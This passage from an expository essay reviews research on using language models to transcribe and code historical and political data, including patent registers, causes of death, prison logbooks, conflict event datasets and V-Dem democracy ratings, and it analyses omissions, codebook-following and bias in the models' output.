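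The register's numbering helped catch some errors elsewhere in the dataset. Where a 9 had printed faintly, Gemini read patent 609 as 600. Since two patents should not share a number, a program flagged the duplicate and an assistant corrected it. Misread titles could not be caught this way because titles follow no such rule.

The results are good evidence that a model can match careful students on printed German. But Griesshaber and Streb improved their prompts on the same 41 pages they used for the test, so the models' scores are probably a little too high. Ferrara calls this practice circular and advises setting aside some hand-coded cases for the final test. Comparison with the model's output also guided the corrections to the reference, so an error that the students and the model shared could remain in it. However, Griesshaber and Streb report that Gemini 3 Pro, released while they were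 writing, seemed to produce a near-perfect dataset from a single short instruction.

Language models don't always beat simpler tools. *Data retrieval from local heritage books* (Stelter and Biehler, 2026) compared language models, purpose-written Python code and manual work on random samples from three of these books, which are genealogies of a village or parish. The Python code consistently did better than the models, especially at avoiding omitted and invented data. Heritage books tend to follow a fixed layout, which probably helps the code. A coded rule that finds no baptism date returns nothing, whereas a model may invent one.

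### Sorting causes of death

In the last step, the researcher replaces the words of the source with a category. Demographers do this with causes of death, usually with the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. Its tenth revision, ICD-10, has more than 14,000 codes. In *Coding historical causes of death data with Large Language Models*, Pedersen, Islam and colleagues (2024) tested three models on the death records of 19,361 people in Ipswich, Kilmarnock and the Isle of Skye between 1861 and 1901. Two experts had coded the records by hand over at least a decade.

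GPT-4's code matched the experts' on the first three characters for 83% of the deaths, but on the full code for only 58%. Standard machine-learning programs, which learn from hand-coded examples, reached 89%. GPT-3.5 reached 69% and Llama 2 40%.

GPT-4 correctly coded 90% of causes of death in terms that doctors still use and 75% of those in archaic terms, which have vanished or changed their meaning. It had trouble with "con", short for consumption (tuberculosis), and "teething", which often appears as a cause of infant death in old registers. The prompt included an instruction not to guess and a special code to use when unsure. GPT-4 used that code for 247 of the roughly 3,300 deaths it failed to code correctly. Ferrara says that a model's own rating of its certainty is unreliable, but that the probabilities it assigns to its tokens help predict which answers are wrong.

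Pedersen and colleagues ran these tests in November 2023 on models that are now several generations old. Current models would very likely score higher. The patent study and the heritage books are more recent, but they concern extraction, and neither shows how well a 2026 model handles a vague Victorian diagnosis.

Hand coding can cover most of a large archive because the same phrases recur. The Copenhagen register has 306,541 burials but only 10,551 distinct causes of death. Ludvigsen coded the 2,320 most common by hand in about six months, and these cover 91% of the burials. A simple program that gave every phrase the category with the most similar spelling coded about half of the phrases correctly. It had no minimum similarity score, so it assigned a category even to phrases that resembled nothing on the list.

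### What the model leaves out

*Havana's Royal Prison Logbooks (1836-98)*, from the Endangered Archives Programme, describes registers that list thousands of men, women and children, free and enslaved. A team in Glasgow and Havana is using a model to transcribe twelve volumes, which contain tens of thousands of pages. After a year of almost daily work, Sanjurjo (2026) writes in *The Machine's Silences* that the model reads the handwriting quickly and mostly accurately. When it makes a mistake, it typically omits something, such as a note in the margin, a second offence, or the short line that records a prisoner's death. He gives no counts, so this is one experienced user's judgement, but two of the five serious errors in the patent study were also omissions.

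Omissions are harder to find than invented details because people usually check a dataset by picking a row and comparing it with the source page. This comparison exposes an invented detail, since the page doesn't support it, but nothing in the table leads the checker to a detail that was left out.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 prisoners died in custody and the model missed the notes recording 30 of those deaths. A researcher who checks the 70 recorded deaths against the registers will find every one correct, although the table gives a death rate of 7% instead of 10%. To find the other 30, someone has to read whole pages and look for deaths missing from the table. A skipped entry in the patent register would leave a gap in the numbering, but a prison register has no count of its margin notes to check against.

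The Havana team plans for errors. It has each page read twice, blind, and records a confidence level for every field. It also keeps inferences in a separate field from what the reader found on the page, along with the evidence for them. A prisoner's age is on the page, for example, but his motive has to be inferred. When Sanjurjo and his colleagues asked models for biographies of the prisoners, the models kept writing stories of adversity and redemption, even after the team changed the prompts to prevent it. The registers mostly record reoffending, transfers, fever and release, without comment.

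### When the errors distort a test

Many transcription errors do little harm to a statistical test. Bäcker-Peral, Meursault and Severen (2025), in a study that the Philadelphia Fed summarises, had models read American vehicle-registration tables from the twentieth century. They then corrected nearly 700 tables, containing more than 49,000 figures, by hand and ran the same two analyses on both versions. One measured how far car ownership persisted across decades, and the other related it to population growth. The two versions gave statistically indistinguishable results, probably because the misread digits had little to do with how fast a county was growing.

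The danger is differential error, and in archives the errors can vary with several things:

- **Period.** The type in the patent register changed in 1894, and archaic terms become rarer in later death records.
- **Language.** Where a Spanish word was hard to read, one of the models on the Uruguayan pages, Surya, often chose an English word. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) describes the correction of scanned text as highly sensitive to language, period and type of document.
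- **Handwriting.** Suppose one prison clerk's marginal notes are clear and the model misses 5% of them, but his successor's are cramped and it misses 30%. A constant death rate of 10% will seem to fall from 9.5% to 7% in the year the clerks changed.
- **Social group.** In Victorian Britain, a doctor was less likely to have named the cause of death for the very young and the very old, so the register may give a relative's words instead. If relatives wrote longer descriptions, the model will make more errors on these groups: GPT-4 was wrong on 15% of causes of one or two words and 29% of those with five or more.

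When a model assigns vague records to the most typical category, it can exaggerate a trend even if each code looks sensible. An infant's death record from 1861 might give the cause as "teething". A model trained on accounts of Victorian cities, where many infants died of infections, may code the death as infectious diarrhoea, and may well be right. But in a hypothetical town, 300 of 1,000 deaths in 1861 have a named infection as their cause and 200 have a vague cause such as teething or debility. By 1901, doctors are more precise, and of 1,000 deaths, 250 have a named infection and 50 a vague cause. If half of the vague deaths in both years were really infections, deaths from infection fell from 400 to 275. A model that coded every vague death as an infection would show a fall from 500 to 300.

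| Treatment of vague causes | Infections, 1861 | Infections, 1901 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (half were infections) | 40% | 27.5% | 12.5 points |
| Model codes all as infections | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Kept in a category of their own | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

The model's coding makes the fall look 60% larger than it was, because it counts part of the change in the doctors' vocabulary as a change in disease. The result would seem to support Omran's theory of the epidemiologic transition, in which chronic illness replaces infection as the main cause of death. Ludvigsen and colleagues point out that this theory relies heavily on historical cause-of-death data. If the model chose "infection" because it was trained on accounts based on the theory, the extra support is circular.

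A separate category for vague causes understates the fall in this example, but it lets readers see how uncertain the size of the fall is. With 200 vague deaths in 1861 and 50 in 1901, the true fall could be anything from 0 to 25 points. *From Deathbed to Database Using ICD10h* (Reid, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension of ICD-10 that adds codes for archaic terms, so that researchers can follow broad groups of diseases from 1855 to the present. Pedersen and colleagues had to test their models on ordinary ICD-10 because the extension was not yet online. GPT-4 miscoded 41% of the deaths that the experts had classed as debility, and it put all of those miscoded deaths in other disease categories.

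## Coding political events from news reports

Event data record who did what to whom, when and where. Researchers take most of these records from news reports and use them to study questions such as whether talks calm a rebellion or whether armies attack civilians after a defeat. As with archives, the coder works from a text. But the category names are often everyday words used in a narrower sense, and a model's training data usually include a good deal about the governments and armed groups in the story.

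### From verb lists to language models

The first large event datasets, the World Event Interaction Survey and the Conflict and Peace Data Bank, date from the 1970s. *Generating Politically-Relevant Event Data* (2016) describes the projects that replaced them, in which programs coded events under a scheme called CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations). CAMEO has 20 top-level categories, such as "protest", and more than 200 finer ones, each with its own list of verb phrases. The programs search a sentence for a listed phrase and the names of the parties. Two of the best-known machine-coded datasets, ICEWS and GDELT, use CAMEO.

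When a program codes events from a verb list, anyone can see why it chose a code, but it misses any wording not on the list. Hu, Skorupa Parolin and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Codebook Knowledge with NLI and ChatGPT for Zero-Shot Political Relation Classification*, tried a small language model that judges whether one sentence implies another. They gave it 18 short statements of the form "X protested against Y" and asked which ones each news sentence implied. The model sorted events into four broad classes better than a dictionary program with about 81,000 verb patterns.

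POLECAT, a global dataset, is the successor to ICEWS. *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (2023) describes its pipeline, which uses separate steps to identify the event, extract the words that name the parties, and match each name to a unique identifier. Even so, the recipient is often missing. *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026) started from 2.23 million POLECAT records and dropped those with no actor, or with one actor and no recipient. About 556,000 remained, or a quarter.

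General-purpose language models can now do all of the event coding from a prompt. *MDAF* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses one to turn government texts about China from the five English-speaking intelligence allies into event records. The model first separates the events in a passage, because a model that handles several at once may attach one event's actor to another. It then codes each event on seven dimensions, including the government's stated motive. The nine motive categories, such as "threat-based" and "economic-interest", come from the main theories of international relations. If a researcher uses these codes to test those theories, the evidence may be circular, because the model may have supplied the motive a theory would predict instead of finding it in the text.

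People still code some of the most widely used conflict data, including ACLED and UCDP, and researchers usually judge machine-coded data against them. But good coding can't make up for what the news leaves out. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, downloaded ACLED's African data every week for almost a year. For the week of 17 June 2024, the 30 June download contained 445 events, and the December version contained 870. Events in countries with tighter political control tended to appear later, so a comparison of the most recent weeks would make those countries look calmer than they were. The delay matters little once the late reports are in, but it is a differential error that arises before coding begins.

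### The PLOVER scheme

POLECAT uses PLOVER (Political Language Ontology for Verifiable Event Records), a simpler scheme than CAMEO. PLOVER drops CAMEO's 200 finer codes and keeps 15 to 18 categories, depending on the version. Each category belongs to one of four classes: verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict or material conflict. These combine into two broader classes, cooperation and conflict.

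An event's code depends on both what the act is and whether it has happened. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* with a news report about Salaheddine Sidhoum, an Algerian human rights activist who held a 24-hour hunger strike in prison to protest abuses by the security forces. They wrote two variants of the report, one in which he announces the strike and one in which he ends it after negotiations.

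| What the report describes | Category | Class |
|---|---|---|
| He announces a hunger strike | THREATEN | Verbal conflict |
| He holds the hunger strike | PROTEST | Material conflict |
| He ends it after negotiations | YIELD | Material cooperation |

Under the rules there is one protest, one threat and one concession, and the concession counts as cooperation. A coder who relied only on the words "hunger strike" would record three protests. Hu and colleagues describe a fourth case, in which Indonesian students agree to suspend a demonstration. The code is AGREE, because the students have promised to ease a protest but have not yet done so.

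Other rules cover events that fit more than one category. People who march to demand reforms are both protesting and making a request, but PLOVER codes the event as PROTEST because it gives material conflict priority over verbal conflict.

### Answers that don't come from the codebook

A model can code a report without applying a codebook's rules, because it has already learned what "protest" usually means. The usual meaning gives the right code for many reports, but research projects define protest in different ways. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or policy, while CAMEO excludes them. If a researcher used CAMEO's definition to study a government that buses in crowds to cheer its leader, and the model counted those crowds as protests, the data would show unrest growing just when the government was organising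 its supporters.

The model may also rely on its prior associations with the people involved. A report might state that soldiers killed four men in a village and leave open whether the men were armed. A model trained on many accounts of this army fighting insurgents may code the event as a battle, but might code the same sentence about a rebel group as an attack on civilians. Both this and reliance on the usual meaning of a label are forms of the model prior. Reliance on the label's usual meaning makes the data measure a different concept from the one in the codebook, while reliance on associations with the actors makes the errors vary with the actor, which is often the variable the researcher wants to study.

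An ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish these habits from rule-following, because both usually lead to the same answer. Researchers have therefore begun to alter the codebook or the text and check whether the answers change as they should.

### Tests of rule-following

He and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model sorted 1,033 news sentences, with the two parties marked, into 15 PLOVER categories. With only the category names in the prompt, the average macro-F1 was 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and an enriched codebook, with examples and rules for hard cases, raised it to 0.633. The codebook made little difference in telling cooperation from conflict, where the score rose from 0.893 to 0.914.

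So the models did use the codebook, but Hu and colleagues' older system scored 0.824 on the same 15 categories. It uses hand-written statements and a fixed sequence of steps to work out what the act is and whether it has happened. For models of this size, building the rules into a program worked much better than putting them in the prompt.

He and colleagues then ran three probes on 312 of the sentences. In the order probe, they reversed or shuffled the codebook entries. In the generic-label probe, they replaced the category names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on. In the swapped-mapping probe, they moved every name to a different definition, so that the definition of protest now carried the name MOBILIZE. The table gives the correct answer for the completed hunger strike under each probe and the models' average result with the enriched codebook. (Weighted F1 is like macro-F1, except that common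 categories count for more.)

| Change to the codebook | Correct answer | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| None | PROTEST | 62% of answers correct |
| Entries in reverse order | PROTEST | 21.2% of answers changed |
| Neutral names | The placeholder on the protest definition | Weighted F1 of 0.519 |
| Names swapped | MOBILIZE | Weighted F1 of 0.081 |

Reversing the order of the categories changed the codes of about one event in five. This change can't be seen from accuracy alone, which stayed almost the same, at 0.625 against 0.619, because about as many answers became right as became wrong. Two teams using the same model, definitions and news could publish datasets that disagree on a fifth of their rows because one team listed the categories in reverse order.

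He and colleagues warn against taking the score of 0.081 as proof that the models ignored the definitions and went by the names, because they renamed the entries but left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Under the instructions, a protest to make a request was still to be coded as PROTEST, and the definition of REQUEST still referred to PROTEST by its old name. A model that kept to the old names was therefore following part of its instructions. The generic-label probe has a milder version of the same flaw. The order probe does not have it, and its result is the most reliable of the three.

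Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, had introduced many of these probes. They collected three real codebooks, which cover political violence in Pakistan (12 categories), protests in the United States (8) and statements in party manifestos (142), and proposed seven tests:

- whether the model returns only labels that exist in the codebook
- whether it gives the right label for a definition copied word for word from the codebook
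- whether it gives the right label for the codebook's own examples
- whether its answers stay the same when the categories change order
- whether it obeys an added exclusion rule
- whether it still works with neutral label names
- whether it follows the definitions when the names are swapped

Three of the four open models that Halterman and Keith tested, which had 7 to 12 billion parameters, did well on the simple tests of copying and matching, but all four were sensitive to order. The exclusion test is the most informative because it involves no conflict between old and new names. For this test, they added a note to a category saying it does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to some documents. A model passes only if it drops the label when both the note and the elephant sentence are present, and keeps it in the other three combinations.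 The two models given this test did poorly.

Some of their errors on real texts have the same cause. Mistral, one of the models, labelled a manifesto passage on education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. It also labelled an event RALLY when the first sentence contained the word "rally" but the event fitted the definition of a demonstration. With the Pakistani codebook, Mistral scored higher when Halterman and Keith gave it only the category names than when they gave it both names and definitions.

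In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (November 2026), Mishra, Gupta and colleagues extended the swapping test on the same three datasets. They moved every definition to a different label in ten ways, gave Mistral 1,000 documents from each dataset, and counted how many of its answers matched each assignment.

| Dataset | Matches the new definitions | Matches the original labels | Matches neither | Invalid |
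|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 11% | 56% | 32% | 1% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 65% | 1% |
| Party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 58% | 9% |

For the Pakistani data, the model's label usually matched neither the old nor the new assignment, so the model seems to have been confused more often than it kept to the old names. The prompt may have contributed, because Mishra and colleagues left the text of each entry unchanged, and some entries in Halterman and Keith's version of this codebook name the categories. One entry, for instance, gives the murder of an imam as an example and explains that it is an ASSASSINATION. The American protest codebook has no worked examples, so it should have less of this problem. With that codebook, the model kept the original label five times as often as it followed the new definition.

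Mishra and colleagues also tested two common ways of improving a model. One is fine-tuning, or further training on hand-coded cases. It raised accuracy on all three datasets for both models, but it also taught them to reproduce the original coders' decisions. When the definitions changed, the fine-tuned models were 5 to 29 percentage points more likely to keep the original labels. Fine-tuning reliably increased rule-following in only one of the six combinations of model and dataset, by 2 points.

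The other method adds similar hand-coded cases to the prompt as examples. With 20 examples for each Pakistani report, Mistral's weighted F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.77. But taking the most common label among those examples, without a language model, achieved about 90% of that gain. When every definition changed but the examples kept their old labels, Mistral almost never followed the new definitions (weighted F1 between 0.02 and 0.03). When Mishra and colleagues relabelled the examples to match, the score rose to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset. A project that rewrites its definition of protest but keeps its old examples may therefore still measure the old concept.

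The largest model in these experiments was Llama-3.3-70B, released in 2024. On 200 documents from each dataset, it also matched the original labels more often than the new definitions (57% to 24.5% on the American protests). For PLOVER, the closest result to a frontier model's comes from Hu and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 reached a macro-F1 of 0.767 on the four broad classes. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, reached 0.784 in He and colleagues' tests with short definitions. These are accuracy scores, and none of the three teams ran the probes on a current frontier model. The best models of late 2026 follow long instructions much more reliably than the models in these studies, so the failure rates are very likely too high for them. The rates are still relevant to the many projects that choose small open models because they are cheap and other researchers can rerun them exactly.

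### Soldiers, rebels and civilians

Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, looked for actor-related bias in language models. They had six models sort 1,000 ACLED events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon into ACLED's six event types. Half of the events involved state forces and half involved other groups. Four models were general-purpose, with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, had been further trained on 81,104 African events from ACLED.

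The hardest distinction is between a battle, which is a fight between armed groups, and violence against civilians. In one of the study's examples, police kill a suspected Boko Haram fighter and arrest another, which counts as a battle. In another, soldiers fire at a building they believe holds separatists and injure a woman, which counts as violence against civilians.

The general-purpose models mostly erred by coding battles as violence against civilians. Gemma 3 did this with 62 of the 339 battles in Cameroon (18%) and 46 of the 409 in Nigeria (11%), and never made the opposite mistake. Llama 3.2 miscoded 10% and 6% in the same way. The two fine-tuned models confused the categories in at most 1% of cases. Part of the difference probably comes from the prompt, which named the six event types without defining them. Without ACLED's rule, a model may reasonably code a one-sided killing as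 an attack on a civilian. Adding examples to the prompt did not reliably help. OLMo 2 miscoded 3% of the battles in Cameroon with three examples per category and 11% with five.

The test was also easier than coding from the news. The models read ACLED's notes, short descriptions written by coders who had already picked out one event, identified the parties and left out the rest of the story. Halterman and Keith's Pakistani texts were also coders' summaries, which they say made the task easier in most cases. Their American texts were full news articles with a median of 437 words. Fine-tuning raised Mistral's score by 0.29 on the summaries but only 0.07 on the articles, and they suspect the articles' length explains the smaller gain.

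Fine-tuning on ACLED's notes may also teach a model ACLED's writing habits. Muki and Owolabi identified the word or symbol that most influenced AfroConfliBERT in each of 20 events, and in 8 of them it was a punctuation mark. The fine-tuned models, which were 94% to 97% accurate, may therefore be less accurate on ordinary news.

Muki and Owolabi's central claim is that a bias in favour of state actors survives fine-tuning. In Nigeria, AfroConfliBERT labelled state actors' events as violence against civilians 31 percentage points less often than other groups' events, and AfroConfliLLAMA 32 points less often. Muki and Owolabi write that this holds "in identical tactical contexts", but the measure compares all state actors' events with all other groups' events, whatever happened in them. Even a perfect coder would show a gap if state forces attacked civilians in a smaller share of their events.

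According to its accuracy figures, AfroConfliBERT disagreed with ACLED on 28 of the 1,000 Nigerian events. With 500 events in each group, each disagreement can move the gap by at most 0.2 points, so all 28 can move it by at most 5.6. ACLED's own labels must therefore contain a gap of roughly 25 points or more, and most of the supposed bias was already in the human coding. The study can't show whether that gap reflects what happened in Nigeria or the habits of journalists and coders.

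A better measure is how often the model recognises events that ACLED classes as violence against civilians, compared across kinds of actor. Mistral recognised them 22.5 points less often in Nigeria when state forces were responsible, a serious gap, but showed no clear difference in Cameroon. OLMo 2 missed state violence more often than violence by other groups in Nigeria, and less often in Cameroon. Among the fine-tuned models, AfroConfliLLAMA recognised Nigerian state violence 6.6 points less often (p = 0.026), but one result at that level is unsurprising in a table with 24 such comparisons. AfroConfliBERT had a clearer bias in Cameroon, where it wrongly attributed violence against civilians to state forces 8.4 points more often than to other groups. So fine-tuning left some actor bias, but it was much smaller than the headline figure and did not consistently favour the state.

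Even a gap in recognition doesn't prove that the actor's name caused it, since the state's attacks may be harder to classify. An actor swap can test this by changing only the actor's name in the text. Muki and Owolabi's swaps changed the label in at most 13% of cases in Cameroon and 20% in Nigeria, depending on the model. Harmless edits, such as replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday", changed labels at rates that did not differ significantly from these. However, the swaps they list mostly replace one term for state forces with another, such as "military" with "security forces", so they provide little evidence about how labels would change if soldiers were replaced with rebels.

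Loaded words had a clearer effect. Adding "unprovoked" to a Nigerian note changed the label in 21% of 114 trials, compared with 4% for harmless edits. The study's most striking figure, a 67% rate of change after adding "violating human rights", comes from only six trials. ACLED's notes use fairly neutral language, so the effect could be larger on raw news, which includes government statements and partisan newspapers. When Muki and Owolabi asked the general-purpose models to explain their answers, the explanations mentioned the added words in only 8% to 18% of the cases where the answer had changed.

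### How such errors distort a theory of state violence

Language models can badly miscount state violence. Halterman and Keith scored models on 4,495 Pakistani reports, which included 90 attacks by government forces on civilians. Before fine-tuning, Mistral found about 42 of these, but only 9% of the events it gave this label were such attacks, so it must have reported roughly 470. It also recognised only about 1% of the 181 government attacks on armed groups.

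Coding errors can also create a false trend. Suppose a province has 100 attacks on civilians in each of two years, while the number of battles rises from 100 to 500. A model that miscodes 18% of battles as violence against civilians, as Gemma 3 did in Cameroon, would report 118 attacks in the first year and 190 in the second. This false increase would appear to confirm a theory that heavier fighting makes armed forces turn on civilians.

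Actor bias mainly harms comparisons between actors. Suppose a theory holds that rebels attack civilians more often than armies do, but each side actually has 400 attacks on civilians among 1,000 events. If the model recognises 90% of the rebels' attacks and 67.5% of the army's, which is the gap measured for Mistral in Nigeria, it will record 360 and 270. Rebels will then seem to attack civilians a third more often, and a difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 samples.

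Comparisons of the same army over time are more reliable. If its attacks fall from 40% of events to 20% after foreign observers arrive, the same model will report a fall from 27% to 13.5%. The decline is smaller in percentage points, but the share still halves. This works only if the model's bias stays constant. A model trained on accounts of the observers' success might interpret ambiguous reports in the army's favor more often for the period after they arrived.

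A belief about particular governments can make the evidence circular. Political scientists have long argued that democracies use less violence against their own people. In a hypothetical dataset, democracies and dictatorships each have 1,000 army operations. In each group, 200 are clearly attacks on civilians, 600 are clearly battles, and 200 are unclear because the army says the dead were militants and nobody else was there. Half of the unclear cases were really attacks on civilians, so the true rate of such attacks is 30% for both kinds of government.

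| | Democracies | Dictatorships |
|---|---|---|
| Clear attacks on civilians | 200 | 200 |
| Unclear cases that the model codes as attacks | 0 | 200 |
| Share of operations coded as attacks | 20% | 40% |
| True share | 30% | 30% |

If the model accepts claims by the democracy's army and discounts those by the dictatorship's, the coded data will show a twofold difference that appears to support the theory. A person who checks the codes against the reports will find it hard to call any of them wrong, because each unclear report fits either code.

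## Coding countries and past societies from memory

When a model codes from memory, its answer comes entirely from its prior. Readers have no text to compare the code with, as they would if the model had coded a patent register or a news report.

A model's prior about a country or past society comes from encyclopedias, textbooks, journalism and scholarship, but also from earlier datasets, their codebooks and articles about their findings. Suppose a model rates media bias in Niger as 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. It may have learned about Niger's press from news reports, in which case the rating resembles an expert's judgement. It may have seen V-Dem's score for Niger in an earlier year and copied it. Or it may have read little about Niger and learned only that countries with military governments tend to score low. The rating would be 1 in each case, so a reader can't tell from it which one happened.

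Economists already build datasets largely this way. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, to list each year's important events between pairs of countries from 1960 to 2024 and score each event from −10 (most hostile) to +10 (most cooperative). The model recorded six events between the United States and Russia for 2022, the year of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Six events can't cover such a year, so the pair's score depends heavily on which ones the model chose.

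### Rating 171 countries

Weidmann and colleagues put 53 V-Dem questions about 171 countries to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1. They chose only questions that call for judgement and left out factual ones, such as the year a country introduced universal suffrage. All the questions concerned 2023, and they compared the models' answers with V-Dem's 2024 release. That release came out after both models' training cutoffs, so neither model could have been trained on the experts' ratings for that year.

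The models almost always answered. GPT-4o declined 5 of the 9,063 questions and Llama 129, and neither ever gave a score outside the scale.

For each country, Weidmann and colleagues calculated the correlation between the model's 53 scores and the experts'. The average was 0.64 for GPT-4o, with a high of 0.88, and 0.50 for Llama, with a high of 0.81. A correlation within one country measures how well the model distinguishes that country's stronger institutions from its weaker ones, but not whether it ranks countries correctly. It can also overstate agreement, because some questions have a top score of 3 and others 4. If the experts and the model both gave a country the top score on every question, the correlation would be perfect simply because the scales differ in length.

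GPT-4o scored countries 0.28 points lower than the experts did on average, and lower in about 80% of countries. Llama scored them 0.5 points higher on average, and higher in 97% of countries. Both models came close to the experts where the experts agreed with each other, but as the experts' disagreement grew, GPT-4o's scores fell further below theirs and Llama's rose further above. The models were thus least useful for the countries with the most expert disagreement, where V-Dem most needs help.

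The models' lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain these gaps. Weidmann and colleagues examined El Salvador and Niger more closely on four indicators that are easy to observe, such as bans on political parties, and four that are hard to observe. Llama rated El Salvador well above the experts even on the easy indicators. GPT-4o rated Niger too low on both kinds, while Llama did well there. GPT-4o's ratings may have been too low partly because it scored all of 2023 by the last five months, after Niger's army overthrew the elected government in July.

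### Averaging two models

Averaging the two models' scores reduced the difference from the experts to about 0.1 points, for easy and disputed countries alike. The models' slants partly cancelled because Weidmann and colleagues happened to choose one model that leaned up by 0.50 points and another that leaned down by 0.28, and (0.50 − 0.28) / 2 = 0.11.

In a hypothetical example, experts give an average of 3 to a group of easy countries and 2 to a group of disputed ones. The slants below match the study's overall averages and, as in the study, grow with expert disagreement.

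| Coder | Easy countries | Disputed countries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 | 3.22 | 2.78 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 1.44 | 1.56 |
| Average of the two models | 3.11 | 2.11 | 1.00 |

These slants vary with how disputed a country is, so they are differential errors. A uniform slant would leave the gap between the groups unchanged and do little harm to a regression. Here, one model cuts the gap by more than half and the other increases it by half. Averaging the two recovers the true gap exactly, but if the researcher had paired Llama with another model of the same slant, the gap would still be 0.44.

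To find out which way each model leaned, Weidmann and colleagues had to compare it with the experts, whose work the models were supposed to replace. They acknowledge that combining models requires measuring their "attitudes" beforehand. These measurements don't carry over reliably, because a new version of a model may lean differently, and so may the same version when the question concerns 1923 instead of 2023.

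They also suggest replacing the simple average with a statistical adjustment like the one V-Dem applies to its experts' ratings. But comparing raters shows only which are severe relative to the rest. If all the models lean towards the same view of a country, the method will treat that view as the truth.

### The dispute over V-Dem's experts

Human ratings may also be biased. V-Dem's data show a worldwide decline of democracy in recent years, but in 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that much of this decline could come from the coders. Experts who believe that democracy is failing may rate countries lower, and the lower ratings then strengthen that belief. Partly in response, Weidmann and colleagues turned to language models, which might lack such biases.

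Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested the argument on 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those who coded in 2024. Of these experts, 88% said global democracy had declined over the past decade. Those who saw a larger global decline also tended to see a decline in the country they knew best. The causation could run either way, since someone who watches democracy weaken in her own country may assume it is weakening elsewhere.

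The team therefore randomised the order of the questions. About half of the experts answered a question about global democracy before questions about their own country, and the other half did the reverse. On a scale where 0 is a substantial decline and 1 a substantial improvement, the average rating of local democracy was 0.31 among experts who answered the global question first and 0.35 among the others. The 95% interval for this difference runs from −0.11 to 0.02, so the difference may be due to chance. Ratings of the country's restaurants, which the team had added as a comparison, fell from 0.71 to 0.63 when the global question came first, a statistically significant drop.

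The experiment is too weak to support Marquardt and colleagues' conclusion that experts can keep the two kinds of judgement apart. The intervals for democracy and restaurants overlap heavily, so the effects may well be the same size. Changing the order of two questions also reminds experts only mildly of something nearly all of them already believed, and it can't undo years of reading about democratic decline.

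Their analysis of actual coding is more informative. They compared each expert's ratings for about 2012 and 2023 with what the expert said about global trends. On a scale where −1 is a fall from the top rating to the bottom, a simulation based on that relationship predicted an average change of −0.03 with the survey's mostly pessimistic experts, and +0.04 if they had been equally optimistic. Any effect of global pessimism on the ratings is therefore probably small, but it could still matter for a global average that moves slowly. V-Dem, which has an interest in the result, published the study in its own working paper series.

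GPT-4o and Llama differed by 0.78 points on average, nearly a fifth of the length of a five-point scale. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the experts' 0.07, because it measures a difference in level and theirs measures a difference in change over a decade. But the two figures give little reason to think a single model is less biased than the experts. A model can't settle the argument about V-Dem either. Its training text probably includes V-Dem's annual reports and years of journalism about democratic decline, so a low rating for a recent year may repeat the experts' account.

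### Agreement with a dataset the model has seen

Researchers usually validate a model's recall-based codes against a published dataset. If the model learned that dataset in training, high agreement shows mainly how well it remembers the data. A researcher who then uses the codes to confirm a finding from that dataset counts the same evidence twice.

Testing a model on V-Dem ratings released after its training cutoff, as Weidmann and colleagues did, only partly guards against contamination, though they write that it rules it out. V-Dem had already published its ratings up to 2022, and most of a country's ratings stay the same from one year to the next. A model that remembered the 2022 ratings could do well on 2023 by repeating them.

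Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the test with newer models that all finished training after the 2024 release. They compared OpenAI's low-cost GPT-6 Luna, the open model Qwen3.8-27B and JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

| Model | Average correlation with V-Dem |
|---|---|
| JEV | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 |
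| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.50 |

All the models did worse on ratings that had changed since 2022, which may have been because they remembered the older scores or because recent events are hard to judge. However, GPT-6 Luna could have learned the 2023 ratings and still did no better than GPT-4o, so it can't have memorised many of them. Denney and DiGiuseppe ran it with its reasoning mode off, and it is not OpenAI's strongest model, so the table is weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do.

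GPT-6 Luna chose the same score as the experts 52% of the time. The probabilities it gave its answers were off by 39 percentage points on average, almost entirely because they were too high, so anyone relying on them would expect far fewer disagreements with the experts than there were.

Denney and DiGiuseppe also looked for signs of memory in a second recall task. The model is given the names of two European parties and picks the one that was more right-wing in a given year, and a statistical model turns hundreds of thousands of these answers into a left-right scale. JEV's scale had an average correlation of 0.88 with the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place parties from left to right. If JEV had learned those placements, it should do worse on parties that the survey leaves out. The survey can't be used to check those parties, so Denney and DiGiuseppe compared JEV's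 scale with scores from party manifestos. The average correlation was 0.62 for parties in the survey and 0.47 for the rest.

Memorization would explain the gap, but so would a model having less information about less famous countries. Of the 966 cases outside the survey (each a party in an election year), 774 were in countries that the survey did not cover that year. Under either explanation, this evidence implies that the agreement researchers measure will overstate the quality of a model's other codes, because they can check the model only where expert data exist but mostly want codes for cases without such data.

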